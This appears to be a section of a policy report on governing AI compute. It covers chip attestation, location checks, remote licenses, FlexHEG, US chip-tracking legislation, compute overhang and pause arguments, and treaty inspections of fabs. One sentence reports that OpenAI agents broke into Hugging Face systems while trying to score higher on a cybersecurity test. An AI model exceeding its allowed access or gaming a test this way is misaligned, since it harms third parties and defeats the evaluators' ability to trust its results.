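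Chips already ship with attestation because cloud customers want evidence that nobody has tampered with the machines they rent. But Nvidia didn't design it to withstand an owner who attacks the chip in a laboratory. Ansari also reported in April 2026 that it couldn't yet cover workloads spread over several GPUs, while a frontier training run uses thousands. Nvidia has indicated that a future generation will cover such workloads.

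A location check uses the same key together with a clock. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so:

maximum distance in km = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply after 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 900 km away. It cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. The random number prevents the owner from preparing a reply in advance.

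A location check that times a chip's replies to a server can prove that the chip is near the server, but not that it is far away. A 40-millisecond reply could come from a chip 6,000 km away or from a nearby one on a slow network. A smuggled chip may never reply, because its new owner can disconnect it. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, therefore recommends following up suspicious results with physical inspections. It considers these timing checks more robust than inventory software or video inspections, but warns that their significant shortcomings have received too little attention.

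Estimates of the cost differ. Ansari cites a study by Brass and Aarne that estimates a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial", perhaps because someone also has to keep records and investigate leads.

Usage meters would count the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, which engineers use to find faults. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a meter but the weakest against cheating, because firmware can access them. A more trustworthy meter would need new, protected circuits, and no working prototype of one exists.

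Officials could also learn little from a single chip's count. In a training run of 10^26 operations on 20,000 H100s, each chip performs 5 × 10^21 operations. A chip that spent the same six months answering chatbot questions might show a similar total. To enforce a training threshold, officials would need to know which chips had worked together and add up their totals without counting any operation twice.

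A renewable license would let an authority stop a chip remotely. In a design by James Petrie, the chip has an allowance that shrinks as it computes. Before the allowance runs out, the chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to the licensing authority. The authority signs a license containing that number, and the chip checks the signature before topping up the allowance. The owner cannot reuse an old license because the next request will contain a different number. If the authority refuses to sign, the chip stops working when its allowance runs out.

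To make this control hard to disable, Petrie would put thousands of copies on each chip, each guarding a different piece of essential circuitry. Ten thousand copies of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks each copy may need more than 40,000, because protection against physical attacks takes extra circuitry. Another design, which RAND has analyzed, would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells licenses that unlock features on its processors, but it designed them to earn money rather than to resist a hostile government.

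Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would combine several of these functions. A second processor would share a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and check all instructions and data going in or out. It could count operations, enforce a license or record a digital fingerprint of the training data. It could also account for everything the chip did, which would help a developer prove, for example, that no large training run took place. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside and could permanently disable the chip.

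FlexHEG is still a design. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version would work, but they expect early versions to be less secure and think strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has yet published how much the checks would slow the chip down.

| Mechanism | State in December 2026 | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and attestation | Shipping, for cloud security | Near-term for commercial uses; needs R&D to resist governments |
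| Location checks | Nvidia's own software is shipping; an independent server network is a proposal | Near-term in software; needs R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Usage metering | Basic counters are shipping; secure meters are a design | Needs R&D |
| Renewable licenses | Design | Needs R&D; remote shutdown is politically speculative |
| FlexHEG | Design | Needs R&D |

### How fast could they spread?

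If every new chip carried a mechanism from a certain date, rapid growth would help, because new chips would soon outnumber old ones. Suppose installed compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and no old chips wear out. After *n* years, the share of compute with the mechanism would be:

share = 1 − 1/*g*ⁿ

The table compares the recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year with a rate of 1.4 times a year, which is roughly what new fabs and better chips might deliver once chipmakers can't shift any more wafers from phones and PCs to AI.

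| Years after the mechanism becomes standard | Share at 2.6 times a year | Share at 1.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 29% |
| 2 | 85% | 49% |
| 3 | 94% | 64% |

But the old chips would still exist, as they would under a registry of new chips. After three years of growth at the faster rate, the old chips would make up only 6% of the world's compute. A developer that started with 1% of the world's compute and could add no more would have less than 0.06% by then. It could still train any model it could have trained on the day the rule began.

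When the stock of chips grows quickly, a delay in adding controls also leaves more chips without them. Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip meters, and that the meters would take four more years to become widespread enough. If the stock grew 2.6-fold a year, the stock of chips without meters would grow 4.2-fold during 18 months of development and 46-fold during four years. In both cases, new chips would make up 62% of the stock one year after the meters began shipping, but the longer delay would leave far more unmetered compute. Governments would therefore gain more from a simple mechanism that works soon than the percentages alone suggest.

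Governments could extend some controls to old chips. H100s already have the secure hardware for a location check, so their owners could add one through software. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that inspectors might verify chips without built-in security by measuring power use and network traffic from outside, though it is unclear whether this would work in every case. The paper also cites Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips belong to companies Epoch could name. A government could order the companies under its jurisdiction to install the software, but it could not compel smugglers, whose chips it most wants to find.

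More chips also mean more false alarms. If 0.5% of chips failed to respond on a given day because of repairs or network faults, a system covering one million chips would produce 5,000 alerts, and one covering ten million would produce 50,000. Inspectors couldn't check them all in person. CSET recommends making a single organization responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That would at least help inspectors tell a broken server from a missing one.

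### What if buyers can choose a chip without them?

Governments would impose these mechanisms mainly through chip designers, so new fabs that serve the same designers would leave this form of leverage largely intact. If the US government required Nvidia to include a mechanism, Nvidia's chips would have it whether TSMC made them in Taiwan or Samsung made them in Texas. A new designer outside the reach of cooperating governments would weaken this leverage.

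China already has such designers, but their combined output in 2026 should equal only about 1.1 million H100s, compared with 23 million from Nvidia alone. A rule that reached every designer outside China would cover at least 95% of new compute.

That share will fall if Chinese production catches up, and the more ambitious mechanisms may arrive late. Developing and deploying them could take five and a half to eight years in total, so work that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034. By then, China may have had its own supply of DUV machines for several years, though Patel's estimates suggest that it wouldn't use its own EUV machines in volume before 2035. Ansari warns that by the time sophisticated mechanisms are ready, governments may no longer have the power to require them.

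Switching to a Chinese chip is expensive for now. A buyer would need about 4.5 of Huawei's Ascend 950s to match the operations per second of one Nvidia B200, as well as the electricity to run them and new software. Huawei also can't meet demand from its existing customers. A company that merely dislikes reporting its chips' location would probably stay with Nvidia.

A government that fears a remote shutdown in a diplomatic crisis might accept the extra cost, and someone planning a secret training run would have even more reason to. Stricter mechanisms could drive away the buyers that governments most want to monitor, leaving mainly law-abiding companies with controlled chips. Old Nvidia chips without the new restrictions might also sell for more second-hand. A light mechanism on nearly every chip could be more useful than a powerful one that drives many buyers elsewhere.

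### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act would make the United States the first of these governments to require location checks or an equivalent for exported AI chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. That version's main provision, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Secretary of Commerce one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination, as far as is practicable with existing techniques.

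Despite its name, the mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. The Department of Commerce could choose location checks based on signal delay, or just periodic audits of the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, and an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move equipment beforehand. CSET defends this flexibility and recommends letting companies try several methods before the government mandates any.

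The committee's version also applies only to chips that go abroad. American buyers acquired 78% of the world's new AI compute in the first half of 2026, so the requirement would cover at most 22% of new compute. Chipmakers might put the same features in every chip to simplify production, but the bill wouldn't make American owners use them. The bill is an anti-smuggling measure, while the 62% and 85% in the table are based on a much broader rule.

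Congress is now close to passing some form of chip-tracking requirement. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on December 3 that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of chip bills. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, he was the last lawmaker who had to approve attaching them to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House had yet to vote on the text released on December 8, which would require businesses to track their chips, ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, and press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment.

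The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes lawmakers' support partly to criticism of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and doubts about whether the company's leaders had obeyed export law. Huang resigned in November but returned as chief executive before the month ended, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). On December 3, he told senators that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

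In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster acknowledges that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

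Nvidia's location software supports Foster's account. The company announced it for data center customers in December 2025 and released it as Fleet Intelligence. By May 2026 it was generally available for free, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Customers could choose whether to use it, but IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on December 1 that Nvidia would now require it for "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

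Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company where Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 GPUs, is the kind of customer this rule covers. Software that reported each chip's identity might have revealed the shortfall without a visit, but not where the missing chips had gone. A front company could also keep the chips connected until it was ready to ship them.

### Objections and replies

Critics worry that a control built into a chip creates a new way to attack it. Someone who stole the signing keys for a license system could shut down data centers around the world, or keep chips running that should have stopped. Intel's experience is discouraging, since researchers repeatedly found ways around the protection for secure areas inside its processors. Location checks carry less risk because they don't need to be able to stop a chip. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location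 To Tackle Trafficking* that Nvidia says its location-tracking software has no "kill switch".

A chip's owner might also tamper with it. Ansari argues that, against companies and criminal groups, the protection only has to make cheating cost more than compliance. A government with an advanced laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but it would struggle to repeat the work on thousands. Inspectors could therefore aim to detect tampering, using chips that show evidence of it, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to detect the diversion of nuclear material. A weakness introduced during design or manufacturing would be more serious because it could affect every chip in a production run.

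Privacy depends heavily on the mechanism. A location check reveals which chip replied and roughly where it is, while a meter or a FlexHEG processor could expose what a company is developing. Secure hardware might eventually let a developer prove that a run stayed below a threshold without revealing the model or its data, but Ansari sees an unavoidable tension between perfect privacy and perfect verification. For location checks, CSET proposes that an independent organization run the servers under government certification, so that chip companies wouldn't be checking their own sales.

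It is harder to get other countries to trust these controls. Chinese officials warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the plan to add the chip measures to the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). American allies might have similar worries about a license that Washington could refuse to renew. Such a license would let Washington disable chips in other countries, whereas the IAEA cannot switch off a member's reactors.

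Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several governments to approve certain uses of a chip. If all of them had to agree, any one could block every other country's computing. If a majority were enough, a country could still lose access when the others voted against it. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such a system in detail. If the security processor's design were public, foreign experts could look for hidden controls, but they would also need to check that the chips they received matched it.

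The commercial objection is that buyers will avoid monitored chips. Parameter, an investor website, reports that Chinese officials stopped domestic technology companies from buying Nvidia hardware after national security reviews. But Beijing also wanted customers for Chinese chips, so removing the tracking features might not have restored the sales. A location record could be useful to buyers elsewhere. An analyst quoted by Vietnam Star argued that companies could use it to show regulators that their chips had stayed in approved places, which might make export licenses easier to get.

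Nvidia would still have more reason to fight a mandate for on-chip controls during a chip glut, because it would have no waiting customers to replace the buyers it lost.

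## Does rapid chip growth make a sudden jump in AI capabilities more likely?

If many chips sat unused, a developer could train a much larger model than any before it without waiting for new hardware. The resulting jump in capabilities might be larger than regulators or safety researchers had prepared for. AI researchers call this potential for a sudden jump an overhang. Some have used the idea to argue for building AI sooner, and others to argue against making more chips or against pausing AI training.

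### What counts as an overhang?

By the definition in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, there is an overhang to the extent that leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by training with more compute. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

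overhang = log₁₀(largest training run a developer could quickly attempt ÷ largest training run so far)

If a developer used 100,000 chips for its largest training run and could soon use a million for the next, the overhang would be one order of magnitude.

An overhang can build up without any restriction on training, when factories make more chips than developers choose to use in a single run. It can also build up during a pause, when a government stops training runs from growing but factories keep making chips. Without a restriction, a developer can use up the surplus gradually, whenever a larger run seems worth the cost, whereas a surplus from a pause becomes available the day the pause ends, possibly to every developer at once.

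### Altman's argument and his chip plan

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that it might be safer to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. OpenAI uses the term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman was concerned about the "takeoff", the progress from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. A slow takeoff would give researchers more time to make AI safe and society more time to adapt. He thought a slow takeoff was more likely if AGI came early, "due to less of a compute overhang", because the developer would have fewer chips available to scale it up. He also suggested that the most advanced developers might eventually agree to limit how fast their training compute grew.

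A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Seven trillion dollars was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023, according to *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024).

The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, accused Altman of contradicting himself. He argued that if the supply of compute limits how fast the first AGI can improve, making far more chips removes that limit. Lovely doubted that Altman would raise $7 trillion, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double the world's annual spending on chipmaking equipment. He added that cheaper compute speeds up AI without necessarily helping anyone understand it.

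Defenders of the plan replied that building chips early makes later growth smoother. If developers use each batch of chips as it arrives, they can find problems at one scale before moving to the next. The danger, in their view, is that compute gets cheaper for decades before someone suddenly discovers how to build advanced AI.

That reply supports using existing chips sooner, which was Altman's point in 2023, but it does little to support building extra fabs. AI developers were already using all the chips they could get, so the realistic alternative to Altman's plan was a slower expansion, not decades of idle hardware. Extra fabs would also keep making chips after the first AGI arrived, and its developer could use those chips to scale it up. Lovely's criticism therefore seems right, unless the extra chips also made AGI arrive much earlier, when the total stock of chips was still small.

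Altman has since become more open to slowing down. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face systems while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities.

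### Does the 2026 shortage rule out an overhang?

There were few idle AI chips in 2026. In late March, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude were reaching five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that leading developers worried they hadn't spent enough on compute, months after commentators had warned they were spending too much. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

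According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year before ChatGPT came out in 2022, mostly for video games, and could easily switch production to AI chips. The essay uses the term "overhang" for this manufacturing capacity, the digital text available for training, and the office work that people already did on computers. It predicts that the overhang's effect will fade over the next few years.

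This spare manufacturing capacity is different from the overhang that AI Impacts defines, which concerns what a developer could train quickly. But using up the spare capacity makes a jump in AI capabilities from a sudden surge in chip production less likely. Once AI chipmakers can take few more wafers from other products, a rush of orders will raise prices more than output, at least until new fabs open.

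A shortage can still leave an overhang in AI Impacts' sense, because developers can reassign chips that are already in use. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If its largest training run used 100,000, the high end of Barnett's range, then putting all its compute into one run would make that run 17 times as large, an overhang of 1.2 orders of magnitude. OpenAI could train on even more compute if it could rent or buy it from others. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute.

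To use that overhang, OpenAI would have to cut off its customers and stop its other research. Many of its chips are also probably in separate data centers without the fast connections that a single training run needs. A company is unlikely to do this for an ordinary new model, but it might if it believed that one very large run would put it permanently ahead of its competitors. A government could also order it to in an emergency.

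Rapid chip growth can increase the potential for a sudden jump in AI capabilities even when every chip is in use. If most new chips run chatbots and agents, the amount of compute that someone could redirect to training grows with demand for those services. If that demand collapsed, redirecting the chips would become cheaper because their owners would give up little revenue.

A jump could also come from running a model rather than training it, since a cluster that trains a model can run thousands of copies afterward. In a comment on AI Impacts' post, a reader noted that making a model three times larger multiplies the training compute by nine but the compute for running it by only three. If training took the same time, the larger model would need a cluster nine times as large, which could then run three times as many copies. If the model could do valuable research, all the copies could start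 doing it soon after training ended.

### The case against pausing

Some people who worry about AI still oppose a pause in training because they expect it to end in a dangerous jump. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay written in August 2023, breaks their argument into two claims:

- Most progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, will come from studying models that are close to superhuman.
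- After a pause, capabilities would rebound so fast that researchers would have made less progress on alignment by the time AI reached a given level than if there had been no pause.

The essay disputes only the second claim. In its example, AI becomes dangerous after gaining ten points of capability. Without a pause, AI gains one point per period, and researchers can study every stage. A pause holds capability flat for nine periods, and then AI gains all ten points in the tenth. The pause is worse only if researchers learn substantially more from stronger models, AI actually gains all ten points at the end, and the danger begins at ten points rather than at two or seven.

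The essay doubts that AI would catch up fully after a pause. Progress depends on hardware, algorithms, and supporting infrastructure such as software tools and experienced teams. If the pause made all of these less profitable, companies would invest less in them, chipmakers would build less, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the work also has to happen in sequence, so developers couldn't do it all at once when the pause ended.

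A pause could also delay dangerous AI. If it would otherwise have arrived in two years, a three-year pause would delay it by at least a year, even if capabilities jumped as soon as the pause ended.

According to the essay, people who put most weight on studying powerful models often expect the final stage before superhuman AI to last only a couple of years, even without a pause. A pause would take away much of that time only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most, which the essay describes as unlikely.

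AI Impacts frames the disagreement as a choice between two simple models. In one, AI follows an underlying curve, and developers return to it as soon as a pause ends. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause sets AI back by two years. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall between the two. Developers learn from each training run, so a run of 10^28 operations would probably go better if they had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. AI products also bring in revenue, data and talented staff that help to build the next AI system, and a pause would interrupt this.

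### Would factories keep making chips?

Commenters on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* replied that a realistic pause would cap only the largest training runs. People's continued use of existing models would keep the fabs busy. Chip companies have commitments years ahead, so their research spending might not fall for some time. One commenter thought a pause limited to the largest models would leave about 90% of the overhang problem, because hardware and algorithms would improve almost as fast.

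The essay cites the chip shortage of 2023 and argues that if chipmakers expanded cautiously during a boom, they would presumably be even more cautious after losing some demand from their largest customers. The reluctance of TSMC and the memory makers to invest after earlier gluts supports this. But as commenters pointed out, a shortage can also mean that nobody is able to build fabs any faster.

An episode at OpenAI in August 2026 shows how easily chips can move to other work. OpenAI moved its Astra model to more secure systems after finding early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Over the next week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The increase offset about 85% of the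 decline, which implies that the total fell by about 2%.

OpenAI's restriction affected only one class of models at one company, during a chip shortage. A worldwide pause would also affect investors, who fund new data centers partly in the hope of better models. If governments ruled out better models for several years, investors would probably spend less on data centers, even if demand for existing services did not fall.

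The length of the pause also matters. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that Meta's Hyperion data center, which will need more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years to complete, and a major fab upgrade takes about two. Companies would probably finish many projects already well advanced when a pause began, so a two-year pause might reduce chip output very little. A ten-year pause would give them time to cancel later projects. But these lead times could slow the rebound if companies had stopped building the giant data centers needed for the next generation of training runs.

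### How large could the jump be?

One commenter on the essay estimated that a three-year pause would end with training runs 32,000 times larger, after adjusting for better algorithms. The estimate multiplies 64 for cheaper hardware, 64 for better algorithms, and 8 for a yearly doubling in what companies would spend on a single run.

The hardware factor is much too high. The commenter took Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card to be four times as fast as the 3090 at running AI models and expected three more improvements of that size in three years (4³ = 64). But the two cards came out about two years apart, so three such improvements would take about six years. At the rates in the earlier example about training thresholds, the factors for three years would be only 2.6 for hardware and 27 for algorithms (threefold a year). With the commenter's factor of 8 for spending, the result is:

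2.6 × 27 × 8 ≈ 560

The answer depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve tenfold a year, the same calculation gives about 21,000 even with the lower hardware factor, not far below the commenter's figure.

After a pause, developers would have less effective compute than if they had never paused, but the danger is that they would gain it all at once. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, or 125-fold over three years. After the pause, cheaper hardware and higher spending would make the largest run only about 21 times as big (2.6 × 8). Better algorithms would add to effective compute with or without a pause, so developers would have about one-sixth of the effective compute they would have had without one.

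Rules on chip production could change the size of the jump. Suppose governments pause the largest training runs for two years, starting when the world's stock of AI compute is growing 2.6-fold a year. They could let chip production keep growing, freeze it at its current rate, or stop it.

If the stock of compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be 6.8 times as large after two years (2.6²). If production were frozen at its current rate, chipmakers would add about 96% of the current stock each year (ln 2.6, assuming smooth growth until then), and the stock would be 2.9 times as large after two years (1 + 2 × 0.96). If production stopped, the stock wouldn't grow.

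The last two columns in the table assume that algorithms improve threefold a year in every case and that the largest training run can grow in proportion to the stock. Without a pause, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year (5 × 3).

| Chip production during a two-year pause | Stock at the end | Effective compute of the first run afterward | Progress that arrives at once | Remaining delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
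| Keeps growing | 6.8 times | 61 times | 18 months | 6 months |
| Frozen at its current rate | 2.9 times | 26 times | 14 months | 10 months |
| Stops | 1 time | 9 times | 10 months | 14 months |

These numbers are only illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that no chips wear out and that developers can use the whole surplus in their first run, which would itself take weeks or months. Algorithmic progress might also slow during a pause, which would make each jump smaller and each delay longer. None of the rules would remove the existing overhang, because developers could still redirect chips from other work when the pause ended.

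Whether a pause helps alignment research depends on how much more useful stronger models are to study. In the table, if chip production keeps growing, a pause gives researchers 24 months with today's models before the jump. Without a pause, models would reach the same level of capability after 18 months, but researchers could study stronger models along the way. The pause reduces useful research time only if an average month with those improving models is worth more than 1.3 months with today's (24 ÷ 18). If production stops, the break-even figure is about 2.5, so with limits on chip production, even many people who think stronger models are much more useful to study would find a pause worthwhile.

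Governments could also avoid a jump by ending the pause gradually. AI Impacts notes that an overhang does no harm as long as developers cannot evade the cap or get it lifted suddenly. It suggests raising the cap in steps, or replacing it with safety tests during training. A cap that doubled every six months would take almost four and a half years to catch up with a stock that was 6.8 times its original size and still growing 2.6-fold a year. Governments would have to enforce the cap throughout that time, and a court ruling, an election or a rival's breakthrough could end it suddenly.

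### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

AI Impacts searched for overhangs in the history of other technologies. A researcher examined several hundred graphs from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies of sudden progress. The researcher looked for cases where growth was steady, paused because of an outside cause, and then rose rapidly back toward the old trend because an important input had kept improving.

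The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody set a new record between 1939 and 1947, partly because the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and major progress didn't resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put jet engines in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it didn't quite return to the earlier trend. Progress then paused again.

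Optical cables and particle accelerators also improved rapidly after slow periods, but technical problems within those fields had caused the delays. Alcohol after Prohibition was another candidate, because manufacturing in general had improved during the ban. Data on production costs were missing, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

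The researcher suggested several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules, as happened with some genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s. Investors and skilled workers leave an industry during a ban and may be slow to return. A ban can also slow progress in the industry's inputs, if the industry was one of their main buyers. The researcher concluded that after a pause, AI progress would probably resume at a similar or slower rate rather than jump.

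The land speed record fits that last explanation, since fast cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, and the aviation industry kept improving the engines while nobody was setting records. If a pause covered only training, demand for chatbots and AI agents could similarly keep chips improving. One reader similarly objected that research is the bottleneck in many technologies, but the bottleneck in AI may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper.

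The study is good evidence against assuming a full catch-up by default. But it found very few cases that combined an externally imposed pause, a clean end to that pause, and an input that kept improving. All three might occur together in AI, so the study can't rule out a jump there.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a small, voluntary slowdown. The company had delayed its next frontier model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

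In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that companies should slow down enough to develop it safely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him describing six weeks as very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

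The delay may have a much smaller effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had modeled the delay as postponing them by a median of only two to three days, which he thought was a slight underestimate. Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its other research.

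Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps doing it as AI takes over more of the research. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei proposed an industry-wide wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers could keep using the best model already in service, which would be only slightly behind the new one.

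Such short delays would also create little overhang, because at 2.6-fold annual growth the world's stock of AI compute increases by only about 12% in six weeks. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international agreement. Over five years, 2.6-fold annual growth would multiply the stock by almost 120. New fabs and better chips alone might sustain growth of roughly 1.4-fold a year, which would multiply it by about five over the same period.

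## Could governments monitor or limit chip production itself?

An agreement to slow AI for many years would become harder to enforce as factories made more chips, so some proposals cover the factories as well as the chips. The mildest would keep chipmaking in a few places, and the strictest would stop production of new AI chips.

### From export controls to a ban

Barnett recommends keeping the supply chain as concentrated as it is now. At a minimum, governments would let chipmaking machines go only to places likely to comply with a future inspection system. American policy already points in a similar direction. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) describes a US bill that would give allies, particularly Japan and the Netherlands, 150 days to show progress in tightening their equipment controls. After that, the Department of Commerce could step in using the foreign direct product rule.

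The bill and Barnett's test could still lead to different decisions. The US restricts sales to China because China is a rival, while Barnett's test is whether a country would accept verification. A friendly country that refused inspectors would fail that test, while China could pass it by joining an agreement.

A stricter approach would register every AI chip at the factory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes starting with unique chip IDs and a registry, then adding chain-of-custody records and random audits. Under this proposal, only countries with certified AI regulation could import advanced chips.

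Governments could also limit how many chips companies make. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that they agree on what counts as a high-performance AI chip, divide production quotas among their chipmakers, and require a license for output above a set level. For a complete halt, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down.

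Few proposals would limit chip output. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six would track chip production and three would require fab inspections, but only two would cap the number of chips.

### What inspectors would look at

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan so far, a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Scher, Abecassis and their coauthors, including Barnett, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility, but people could keep using existing models.

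Under Article VI of the draft, inspectors would monitor plants that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and logic dies, plants that test, package and assemble the chips, and important inputs such as EUV machines. They would then track each chip through sale and transport until it was installed in a declared facility. Any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could, which would give its owner a strong reason to let them in.

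The draft restricts chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, as long as inspectors tracked the sale. Buying equipment to make AI chips would require the consensus of an Executive Council, which would consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and the rule covers transfers within a country as well as between countries. Read literally, the rule would let China block new AI chipmaking equipment for TSMC's Arizona site and let the United States block it for Huawei.

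Inspectors would also need to tell AI chips from other chips. Under a 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving a former missile plant to check for missiles. A chip's function is much harder to judge from the outside. Scher and colleagues note that today's AI chips have a large amount of HBM and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. The researchers leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex.

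HBM would be easiest to check at a packaging plant, where it joins the logic die. But a definition based on HBM alone would exclude Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which probably uses cheaper memory and makes up about half the company's expected output in 2026. The matrix circuits are a more general sign, but inspectors would have to examine the chip's design to find them, and chipmakers guard their designs closely.

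*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives a hypothetical example of how inspections might work at a fab. The fab would declare its AI chips and chipmaking machines. Inspectors would search for undeclared machines and monitor the gates for chips, machines and construction materials. The machines' suppliers would also report what they had made, so inspectors could compare those reports with the fab's declarations.

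Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip, because a small random sample can reveal large violations. If 1% of the chips in a shipment were in violation, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

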